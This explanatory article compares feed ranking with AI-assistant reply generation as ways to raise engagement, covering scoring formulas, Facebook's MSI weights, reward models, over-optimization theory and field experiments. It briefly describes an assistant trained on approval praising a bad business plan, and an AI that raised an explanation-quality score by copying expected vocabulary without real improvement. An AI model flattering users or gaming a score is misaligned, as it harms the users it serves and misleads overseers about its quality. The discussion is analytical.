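# Ranking existing posts versus generating tailored replies as ways to raise user engagement

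## How a feed chooses posts and how an assistant learns to write replies

Companies that run online products measure engagement, which includes clicks, replies, minutes spent and return visits. They try to raise it because engaged users are more likely to come back and bring in revenue. A social media feed raises engagement by ranking posts that already exist, most of them made by other people. Software scores the posts and shows each user the highest-scoring ones. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude generates a new reply to every message, and its developer can train it on signs that users liked earlier replies.

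Ranking is the older technique. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces it to Amazon's product recommendations in the late 1990s and notes that social media companies adopted it only in the 2010s. Generation can produce content that nobody has posted, so it might raise engagement more than ranking does, fit each user more closely, and be harder for outsiders to check, though any one of these could be true without the other two.

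### Ranking posts

The large feeds work in much the same way. A Knight First Amendment Institute comparison of five platforms describes three shared stages: selecting the posts a user might see, ranking them, and assembling the feed. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) divides Facebook's version into inventory, signals, predictions and a score.

A feed first gathers an inventory, or candidate pool, of posts. Facebook's pool holds more than a thousand posts per person, according to *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). It contains everything the user's friends, groups and followed pages have shared since the user last logged in. Facebook adds older posts the user never saw, and posts the user has seen that have since started a conversation among friends. A small, fast model then cuts the pool to about 500 posts so that there is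 time to run a larger model on each one. X, formerly Twitter, started from roughly 1,500 posts in 2023 and took about half of them from accounts the user did not follow, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026).

A machine-learning model then estimates, for every post still in the pool, the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The model relies mainly on records of past behaviour. Narayanan explains that it in effect estimates how similar people responded to similar posts. X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions in the documentation for its feed code, including replying, enlarging a photo, lingering on the post, blocking the author and reporting the post.

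The system then combines the predictions into one number per post. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights on X, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower. The system sorts the posts by S and makes a few final adjustments. For example, Facebook breaks up runs of videos, and X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly.

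Suppose a user named Maya opens such an app when the pool contains three posts. The company counts a like as 1, a comment as 10 and a share as 5. A friend's holiday photo scores (1 × 0.30) + (10 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.75. These numbers are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score if a comment counts 10 | Score if a comment counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
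| Article attacking cuts to bus routes | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| Cooking video | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Maya sees the article first, although it is the post she is least likely to like. If the company lowers the weight of a comment to 1, the same posts and predictions put the cooking video first and the article last.

Li and Gao likewise distinguish the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from its weights, which express the company's judgment of what each action is worth. X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. One extra percentage point of reply probability therefore increased a post's exposure as much as 27 extra points of like probability. In August 2026, X published new weights, including 5.0 for a reply.

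Because the formula adds reactions together, a post can make up for few reactions of one kind with many of another. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable sources. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility sites with the same total engagement. When they simulated X's feed, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations narrowed the gap considerably. These simulation results depend on Li and Gao's assumptions about users.

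### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented real weights are Facebook's, from 2018. Likes, comments and reshares on the site had fallen through 2017. In January 2018 the company announced, in Mosseri's *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), that it would favour posts that start conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected time on the site to fall. Internal documents described in Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) show a second motive, which was staff's fear that users might eventually stop coming if interaction kept falling.

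The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and settled the weights in little more than a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports from leaked documents that Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how much more people would post in response. The weights for the first half of 2018 were these:

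| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five distinct words or word-like units. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for closeness, such as 0.5 for two members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an event reply and Metz reports 15, but the two accounts otherwise agree. They describe the points as a way to measure the change's success. Narayanan pieced the ranking formula together from the same leak and concludes that the feed also used such weights, multiplying the predicted probability of each interaction by its points, adding the results and adjusting the sum for closeness.

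Internal tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. It also changed what people wrote. Researchers at the company reported in 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the shift to the algorithm. A ranking formula only orders existing posts, but it influences future ones because people who want an audience learn what it ranks highly. Facebook revised the weights several times. According to Narayanan, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, and Metz reports that it planned to give the angry emoji a weight of zero from around October of that year.

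### Training an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network predicts well across an enormous body of text. The model can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably reply helpfully. For example, it might follow a question with more questions.

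To give it better habits, the developer collects judgments about replies. A person may rate a single reply, or read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses these judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a message and a reply and outputs a score r. With comparisons, the standard method fits the scores so that

P(reply A preferred to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

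If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no person has read. It has the same role as the engagement predictor in a feed.

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N. The assistant writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Suppose an assistant answers a question bluntly four times in five and warmly once in five, and the reward model scores the warm reply one point higher. With four drafts, the chance that at least one is warm is 1 − 0.8⁴, so the user gets a warm reply about 59% of the time. With sixteen drafts, the user gets one 97% of the time. Best-of-N doesn't change the assistant's model, and the developer pays for the extra drafts on every message.

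Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. (These weights are unrelated to the weights in a feed's formula.) Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score. In the example, a β of 0.5 raises the share of warm replies from 20% to 65%, and a β of 0.25 raises it to 93%. The assistant now writes warm replies more often on its first draft, and may also do so for questions that were not part of the training.

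Both methods depend on a reward model that only approximates what people think. With too much optimization against that model, they produce replies that score well but that people don't like, a failure known as over-optimization. One remedy is to keep the reward model up to date. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure that pauses training every few hundred steps so that the current model can write new replies and a grader can grade them. The reward model is retrained on those grades before training resumes. The grader in the paper is a stronger AI model, though people could do the grading instead.

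### Whose judgment trains it

The judgments can come from paid annotators or from end users. Annotators follow written instructions and usually judge replies to messages that someone else wrote. A developer can tell them to check facts or to mark down flattery. End users get no instructions, and the developer treats it as approval when they press a thumbs-up, give a rating, or keep talking.

Approval signals are plentiful and come from the product's users, but they are hard to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback from real conversations improved results on one benchmark, MT-Bench, but not on a harder one. Users may also press the thumbs-up for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that engineers at Meta found people often did so while exchanging thanks and good wishes at the end of a chat, and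 that the company came to use such signals only to help choose among drafts.

A feed also makes separate predictions for each user, whereas a standard reward model learns one scale for everyone. In *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*, Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to using a single scale for recommendation, where tastes vary widely. An assistant trained on a common scale can still give very personal replies, because it reads what the user has just written and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. But it doesn't learn individual users' preferences in training unless the developer supplies that information as well.

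### From choosing to writing

Many products combine ranking and generation. Ordering posts is pure ranking. A company adds a little generation when it keeps the article or product the same but writes new text to persuade people to open it, such as an email subject line or an advertisement. This text can differ from reader to reader.

Picking among generated drafts goes further, since the whole message is new. The companion app Chai has chosen its chatbots' replies with one such method, best-of-N. This is still ranking, but the candidates were written seconds earlier, and the system can select only from what the model wrote. Training the model itself to favor certain replies removes the separate selection step.

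A model that generates content can also learn from each user separately. Patron and colleagues built an image generator that takes a user's identity and a desired rating as input. They trained it on 210 people's ratings of about 41,000 photographs, then used it to generate images that a given person would be expected to rate highly. To measure the fit, they used another model trained to predict each rater's tastes. The images matched the predicted preferences, but the raters never saw them, so the study doesn't show whether people would have liked the images made for them.

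The term "generative recommendation" is confusing because it often refers to a model that outputs the identifiers of existing items. Such a system gives each film or product a short code, and a model of the kind used for language predicts the code of the item the user will want next. The model generates only the code, and the film it identifies is already in the catalogue, so this is another method of ranking. Patron and colleagues call it generative retrieval and distinguish it from their own aim of making new items. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "generative recommendation" more broadly, for any recommender with a generative model at some stage, even one that only invents extra training data.

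Since 2026, X's feed has run on a network adapted from Grok, xAI's language model. The network outputs probabilities for existing posts, so the feed still ranks them. One can classify a product as choosing items, rather than generating them, if the items existed before the system began to prepare them for the user.

### Engagement, approval and benefit

Engagement, approval and benefit to the user are easy to confuse, and companies often measure one in the hope of raising another. Engagement means that a person uses the product. Approval is an action that a company interprets as a sign of liking. Benefit means that the person is better off, for example because they are better informed or got help with a task.

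Engagement, approval and benefit to the user can differ in both feeds and assistants. Hagey and Horwitz describe a BuzzFeed post about white people that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, but many of the comments came from readers criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. An assistant may earn a thumbs-up for praising a bad business plan, even if the praise harms the user. It may also help someone a great deal by settling a question in two sentences, which ends the visit.

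Companies know about the gap. Facebook surveys people on whether a post was worth their time and, according to Lada and colleagues, uses the answers when it combines its predictions. The survey answers do not always match the usage figures. In the summer of 2018, with the MSI change in place, many users told Facebook that their feeds had gotten worse, even as tests showed more people using the site each day. A result about one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

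### Three questions and the evidence they need

An A/B test would be the best evidence of whether generating material raises engagement more than ranking existing posts does. This is a live experiment that assigns users at random to different versions of a product. One group would get better ranking, another would get generated material, and the company would track the same outcome for both over the same period. Without such a test, the only option is to compare separate experiments, whose percentages may mean different things. A 2% gain in a feed tuned for ten years could be harder to achieve than a 20% gain in a new chatbot. Results can also depend on how long an experiment runs. Narayanan notes that Facebook found extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

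A product could raise engagement by giving everyone the same appealing thing, so higher engagement does not by itself show that personalization works. To isolate the effect of tailoring, an experimenter can give some people replies fitted to them and others replies fitted to a stranger or to nobody in particular. The matching test for a feed compares each user's own ranking with a list of generally popular posts. Having plenty of personal data does not establish that tailoring raises engagement. According to Narayanan, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok, even though each prediction draws on long records of behaviour.

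Published code gives outside auditors some evidence of how a feed works, but it can leave out the parts that matter. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version of the feed code that X released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision from the timeline users see back to its source and found 13 places where the running system depended on something missing from the release, such as a model, a list or a setting. They sorted the components into four classes: those an outsider can fully reconstruct, those whose logic is visible but whose values are not, those where only the call to an external service is visible, and those present in name only. The components that filter and rank posts fell into the last two classes.

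The same scale could apply to an assistant, with the reward model, the preference data and the training instructions as the components to look for. A fair comparison would give auditors equal access to a feed and an assistant, and record which questions they could answer about each. They might check whether the product favours flattery or outrage, and whether it does so more for some users. The assistant would be harder to audit in one respect, because auditors can look up public posts but can read private replies only if the user or the company hands them over.

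## Theory: what choosing from a pool can achieve and what writing adds

Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much a product can gain by choosing the best item from a pool or by training a model to write new ones. The calculations below use simplified assumptions, so they illustrate how the two methods work but don't predict results for any real product.

### Choosing from a larger pool

Suppose every item in a pool has a score that measures its appeal to one user, and the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the best of 4 items scores 1.03 standard deviations higher than an item picked at random, and the best of 16 scores 1.77 higher. The best of 1,000 items, roughly the size of Facebook's pool for one person, averages 3.24 higher, and the best of a million averages 4.86 higher.

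The gain from choosing the best of N items grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so enlarging an already large pool adds little. Going from 1,000 items to a million adds 1.62 standard deviations, less than the gain from choosing the best of 16 items instead of taking one at random.

Real feeds gain less than these figures, partly because a user who scrolls through 50 posts sees more than the single best one. The top 50 posts out of 1,000 average only 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. An assistant writes each reply afresh, so it doesn't use up its best material in this way. The gain from choosing also shrinks when items resemble each other. If the scores of any two items have a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half as large. This affects an assistant too, because drafts of the same reply are often alike.

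Prediction errors reduce the gain further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the case where the predicted score equals the true score plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as the true scores do, only half of a post's predicted advantage is real. The post with the highest predicted score then has a true score of about 2.3 in a pool of 1,000 and about 3.4 in a pool of a million. At this level of noise, expanding the pool from 1,000 to a million posts helps slightly more than removing the noise.

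### Writing with the same amount of selection

Comparing selection with training requires a common measure of how far each moves a system from its starting point. Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the natural logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, averaged over the new system's outputs and measured in nats. If every output the new system produces had become about 2.7 times as likely, the divergence would be one nat.

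The divergence of best-of-N has a simple formula. Give each draft a number u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of possible drafts that score lower. For a single random draft, all values of u are equally likely. For the best of N drafts, the probability density is N × u^(N−1), which favours values near 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 1,000, the formula gives a divergence of 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper limit. If a model has only two possible replies, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes. The formula is nearly exact when each possible reply is so unlikely that the drafts almost never repeat.

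Suppose a developer trains a model until it has the same divergence from its original version. In the ideal case, training moves the bell curve of scores upward by m without changing its width. This shift produces a divergence of m²/2 nats, so a divergence of D raises the mean score by √(2D).

| Number of items or drafts | Mean score of the best one | Divergence in nats | Mean score of an ideally trained model with the same divergence |
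|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 12.82 | 5.06 |

The trained model scores at most 0.2 standard deviations higher. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no method can improve the average score by more than √(2D) standard deviations if extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution. Actual training may fall well short of this limit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning diverged much further from the original model than best-of-N did for the same improvement. They concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

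Writing therefore applies little more selection than ranking does, and the larger difference is in the material each starts with. Suppose the posts available to a user have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. A model's untrained drafts might average 2, because they answer the user's own question, but vary only half as much. Training to 5.91 nats would raise their average to 2 + (0.5 × 3.44) = 3.72, which is higher than the best post's score. If the untrained drafts averaged 1, the same training would raise them only to 2.72, which is lower.

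The variety of scores in a pool matters as well as their average. According to Mroueh, a better algorithm cannot exceed the limit, but a source that produces extreme scores more often can raise it. Millions of people posting independently might be such a source, since a few posts are far more popular than the rest, but one model's drafts might vary less.

### Fitting one person's taste

Patron and colleagues note that recommender systems implicitly assume that something suitable for every user already exists. A geometric example shows when that assumption is reasonable. Suppose d numbers describe each item, one for each aspect of taste, such as length, humour or technical difficulty. Each item is then a point in d-dimensional space, as is the user's ideal item. The farther an item is from the ideal, the worse it fits.

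Let the ideal item sit at the centre of a ball of volume 1, with N items spread evenly and at random through the ball. Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti (2003), in *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution*, derived the average distance to the nearest point. For large N it is approximately

gap = c × N^(−1/d)

where c is 0.50 in two dimensions and 0.87 in ten.

| Items available | Average gap, 2 dimensions | Average gap, 10 dimensions |
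|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.22 |

If a user's taste has two dimensions, the best of a million items matches it almost perfectly. If it has ten, the best item is still about a quarter as far from the user's ideal as a single random item would be. Halving the distance to the ideal takes four times as many items in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. A model that knew the ideal item and could produce it exactly would reduce the distance to zero.

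The example assumes that items are spread evenly and that all ten aspects matter equally and vary independently. Real tastes and posts cluster, so a person with common tastes will find a close match more easily than the table suggests, but a person with unusual tastes may not.

It also assumes that the system knows exactly what the user wants. Suppose its estimate of each of the ten tastes is typically off by 0.07. A model that writes exactly to this estimate misses the user's true ideal by about 0.22, which is as far off as the best of a million items when the system knows the user perfectly. A ranker using the same estimate misses by about 0.31, because its estimate is wrong and its pool is limited. Writing is still better, but by much less than in the table.

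### What dialogue adds

Conversation can improve the estimate of what a user wants. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million possibilities, if each one rules out half of those remaining. One typed sentence can convey several preferences, and the user can correct the result by asking for something "shorter, and less formal". A feed can also ask questions, as Facebook does in its surveys, but it must then find an existing post that matches the answers.

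Questions take effort to answer, though. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models the trade-off between this effort and the accuracy of the reply. A request leaves n yes-or-no details open, such as whether an email should begin with a greeting. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each user differs from their group on any detail with some probability. The system asks about k of the details and guesses the others. The user's benefit is the number of details the reply gets right minus the number of questions asked.

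In an example with ten details, each user has a 10% chance of departing from their group's taste on each detail, and the majority group contains 80% of users. If the model asks nothing, it does best by always guessing the majority's taste. Majority members then get a benefit of 9 and minority members get 1, for an average of 7.40. If it asks one question and infers the rest from the answer, everyone's expected benefit is 7.38. A second question lowers the average to about 6.9. A system designed to maximize the average would therefore ask nothing, even though one question would raise the expected benefit from 1 to 7.38 for a fifth of its users.

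Dialogue is therefore most valuable to people whose tastes differ from the majority's, and most of the value comes early. Park and colleagues treat preferences as fixed, so their model leaves out the possibility that a long conversation changes what the user wants.

### Creators as an indirect generator

So far we have assumed that the pool of posts is fixed, but creators adjust their posts to whatever the ranking formula rewards, as the Polish party's social media team did.

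Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analysed this as a game between creators. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait or outrage. Both increase engagement. Tricks are cheaper, but they annoy users, who skip a post if it would leave them worse off than doing something else. In one version of the model,

engagement = quality + tricks

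user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of a plain post that took no effort. If t and α are both 1, a creator who uses 3 units of tricks needs at least 2 units of quality, or the user will skip the post. So creators who use more tricks also invest more in quality.

However, creators invest only enough to keep the user from leaving, so in this example the user's benefit is zero. If the platform instead recommended posts at random, neither kind of effort would win a creator more views, so creators would publish plain posts and the user would get a benefit of 1. Ranking by engagement can therefore leave users worse off than random recommendations. Once creators have adapted, it can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

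Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between tricks and quality in survey data on tweets shown to 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by the author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may attract them directly.

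Creators make new posts to suit users' tastes, so a feed is less limited than it would be with a fixed pool. Generated replies can still fit an individual more closely, because a post takes time to make and is worth making only if enough people see it. Creators therefore have much more reason to serve a taste that ten thousand people share than one that a single person has. An AI company can serve that single person because writing one more reply costs it very little.

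### Errors in the predicted score

A model that writes replies is also limited, first by its ability. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning only make some of the model's possible replies more likely. A reply that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high it would score.

Errors in the reward model set another limit. To measure their effect, Gao and colleagues needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized replies against the smaller models. As optimization increased, the score from the large model, which counted as the truth, first rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

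- Best-of-N: true gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true gain from best-of-N peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts, and drafts beyond that make the chosen reply worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Training the reward model on more comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the model learned almost nothing.

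Random noise does not explain the fall, because under the noise formula given earlier, choosing by a noisy score wastes some of the effort but still raises the true score. A decline requires errors that optimization can exploit, such as a reward model overrating confident or flattering replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that instead overrates every reply by the same amount. Its ranking of replies is still perfect, so extra optimization does no harm. The paper also cites an experiment by Wahi in which changing a prompt raised a score for the quality of an AI's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The AI had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

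If a reward model's error on every reply is within a certain limit, optimizing against it can lower the true score by at most twice that limit. The danger comes from large errors on unusual replies, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a larger N makes such replies easier to find.

The amount of training data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that, under normally distributed scores, the true gain cannot exceed

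σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given message. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If one reply in a hundred is relevant, a developer needs at least 18,000 comparisons to make full use of the 5.91 nats in the earlier example. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

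Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth over that range, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best achievable score rose in line with √(ln M), and the pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. This slow growth suggests that a large feed's records give it a smaller advantage over an assistant than their size implies. The researchers selected or reweighted replies that a model had already written, so the experiments did not test reinforcement learning itself.

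A feed's predictions also contain errors, but a fixed pool limits how far the feed can exploit them. Picking one post from 1,000 diverges from a random pick by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so developers add a penalty for drift or stop training early. Creators weaken the feed's protection by continually adding posts designed to exploit whatever the formula overrates.

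### When more engagement leaves users worse off

A company that predicts engagement perfectly could still harm its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen when a company cares only about users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping to stop.

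Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 is deliberate and represents what the user really wants. The user consumes items one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v, the value of an item to system 2
- W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing
- q, the "span", or the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more
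- p, the "moreishness", or the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next item automatically

A visit has two phases. While system 2 is still interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but stays for as long as system 1 keeps responding. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. In total,

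items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 anticipates all this and does not visit if the expected benefit is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| Moreishness p | Items consumed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

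The company sees only the middle column. As it makes its content more moreish, engagement triples while the benefit falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. But if more moreish items are also more valuable, say v = 3 + p, the benefit rises slightly until p reaches 0.29 and then declines.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must be either more moreish than the best content or longer in span but lower in value. In their example of the second case, a user searches for how to pair wireless earphones with a phone. One clear video would answer the question, but a series of poor ones keeps the user watching longer. Maximizing engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

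The formulas can also describe generated content, because they don't require the items to exist beforehand. Generating differs from ranking in which values of p, q and v a company can reach. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a feed mixing several sources can achieve only weighted averages of those sources' values. A model that writes new items may be able to reach values outside that range. Suppose the existing sources in the example range from p = 0 to p = 0.5. A ranker that maximizes engagement can then raise it only to three items, with a benefit of 3. A generator that could reach p = 0.8 would double the engagement and reduce the benefit to zero. It could also write more valuable items, but a company that measures only engagement could not tell which it had done.

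A feed can start the next video by itself, while an assistant usually waits for the user to type. In an extension of the model, making a choice interrupts system 1, though previews of the options can reactivate it. Having to type should therefore make an assistant less moreish than an autoplaying feed, and suggested follow-up questions could partly reverse this effect.

For an assistant, the greater risk may be long span with low value, since many people come to it with a task to finish. Incomplete answers and unnecessary clarifying questions both lead users to send another message. In the email example above, the second question added a turn and made the average user worse off.

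*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) applies the idea of two systems to both kinds of product. Its two examples are a music app that a person opens to hear calm music while working, and a psychologist chatbot, where the user deliberately decides whether to start a conversation in a given mode but impulse determines how long it lasts. In both, if the user accepts whatever is offered, an algorithm that maximizes engagement has no incentive to offer what the user would prefer. The user can change the algorithm's behaviour only by turning down the unwanted option often enough to make that option less profitable, and this burden falls on the user.

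Companies could look for these problems in either product. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish. They also suggest inserting breaks, because users who leave when interrupted were probably staying on impulse.

These checks would not catch every harm from training on approval. The model assumes that system 2 judges its own interests correctly. A person who sincerely welcomes an assistant's praise for a bad business plan feels no conflict between impulse and judgment, and would report satisfaction in a survey.

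## Field experiments on feed ranking

Researchers and companies have tested ranking on real users in two main ways. They switch personalized ranking on or off and measure how much people use the product, or they keep the ranking and change its goal. The effects vary widely. Users of one Indian app spent 35% less time on it when it stopped personalizing their feeds, whereas recent improvements to Pinterest's ranking each raised visits and time spent by less than half a percent.

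### Switching ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, these users spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

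A chronological feed is still partly personalized, because users choose the accounts they follow. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a more complete removal of personalization on a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users, given the pseudonym TipTop. From February to December 2023, the platform stopped personalizing the feed for 2 million randomly chosen users and left it unchanged for 6 million others. Kalra analysed 231,814 of these users, all active on the Hindi version. Over one month, those with the altered feed spent 35% less time on the platform than the others, who averaged nearly seven hours. Those with the altered feed viewed only 14% fewer posts, so they spent about a quarter less time on each one.

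The platform's ranker normally represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and looks for posts that match. For the treated users, it instead used random numbers scattered around the average user's list. Over time, the resulting posts resembled an average user's feed, although Kalra describes them as random. The 35% therefore mainly measures the effect of removing tailoring to the individual, and it is strong evidence that tailoring keeps people using a feed.

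Some of the lost time went to competitors. In a survey of more than 8,000 participants, the users with the largest drops in viewing reported spending more time on other platforms. The loss would probably be smaller if every app dropped personalization at once, since users would have no personalized app to switch to.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching feeds in both directions, which was possible because X let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before,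 compared with 77% of those who stayed. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered the index by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Ranking may have a lasting effect because people keep following the accounts they find through it. After the seven weeks, Gauthier and colleagues examined what participants who had originally used the chronological feed would see in it. Those who had been switched to the ranked feed would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not. They use this to explain why political attitudes shifted when ranking was turned on but did not shift back when it was turned off. Effects on engagement could persist in the same way, in which case tests that switch ranking off understate its contribution. But participants who originally used the chronological feed may also have differed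 from the rest, since only 24% had chosen it beforehand.

Ranking a feed for engagement does not always increase activity. Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago built rankers for Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design allows this, and tested them on 2,000 US users for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based ranker increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed, but people did not post, like or share significantly more. A ranker built for one study may predict reactions less well than one a large company has tuned for years.

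*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) compared algorithmic ranking with friends' recommendations in a two-week experiment in January 2022 with 2.14 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app. One group received articles an algorithm chose. The others received articles their contacts had shared, newest first, either with or without the contacts' names. The algorithm showed people slightly fewer articles on unfamiliar topics, but such topics made up a larger share of the articles they opened. That share was 2.8% higher than among users who saw contacts' articles without names. Adding the names raised the share by only 0.7%.

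People generally avoided unfamiliar topics, so the algorithm seems to have been good at finding unfamiliar articles they would open. Huang and colleagues compared the novelty of what people read, not the amount, so the results do not show whether the algorithm increased total reading. The small pool of articles was also a practical limit. Users often ran out of articles from their contacts, and WeChat then filled the gap with algorithmic ones, which made the groups more alike.

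### Position and tailoring on Reddit

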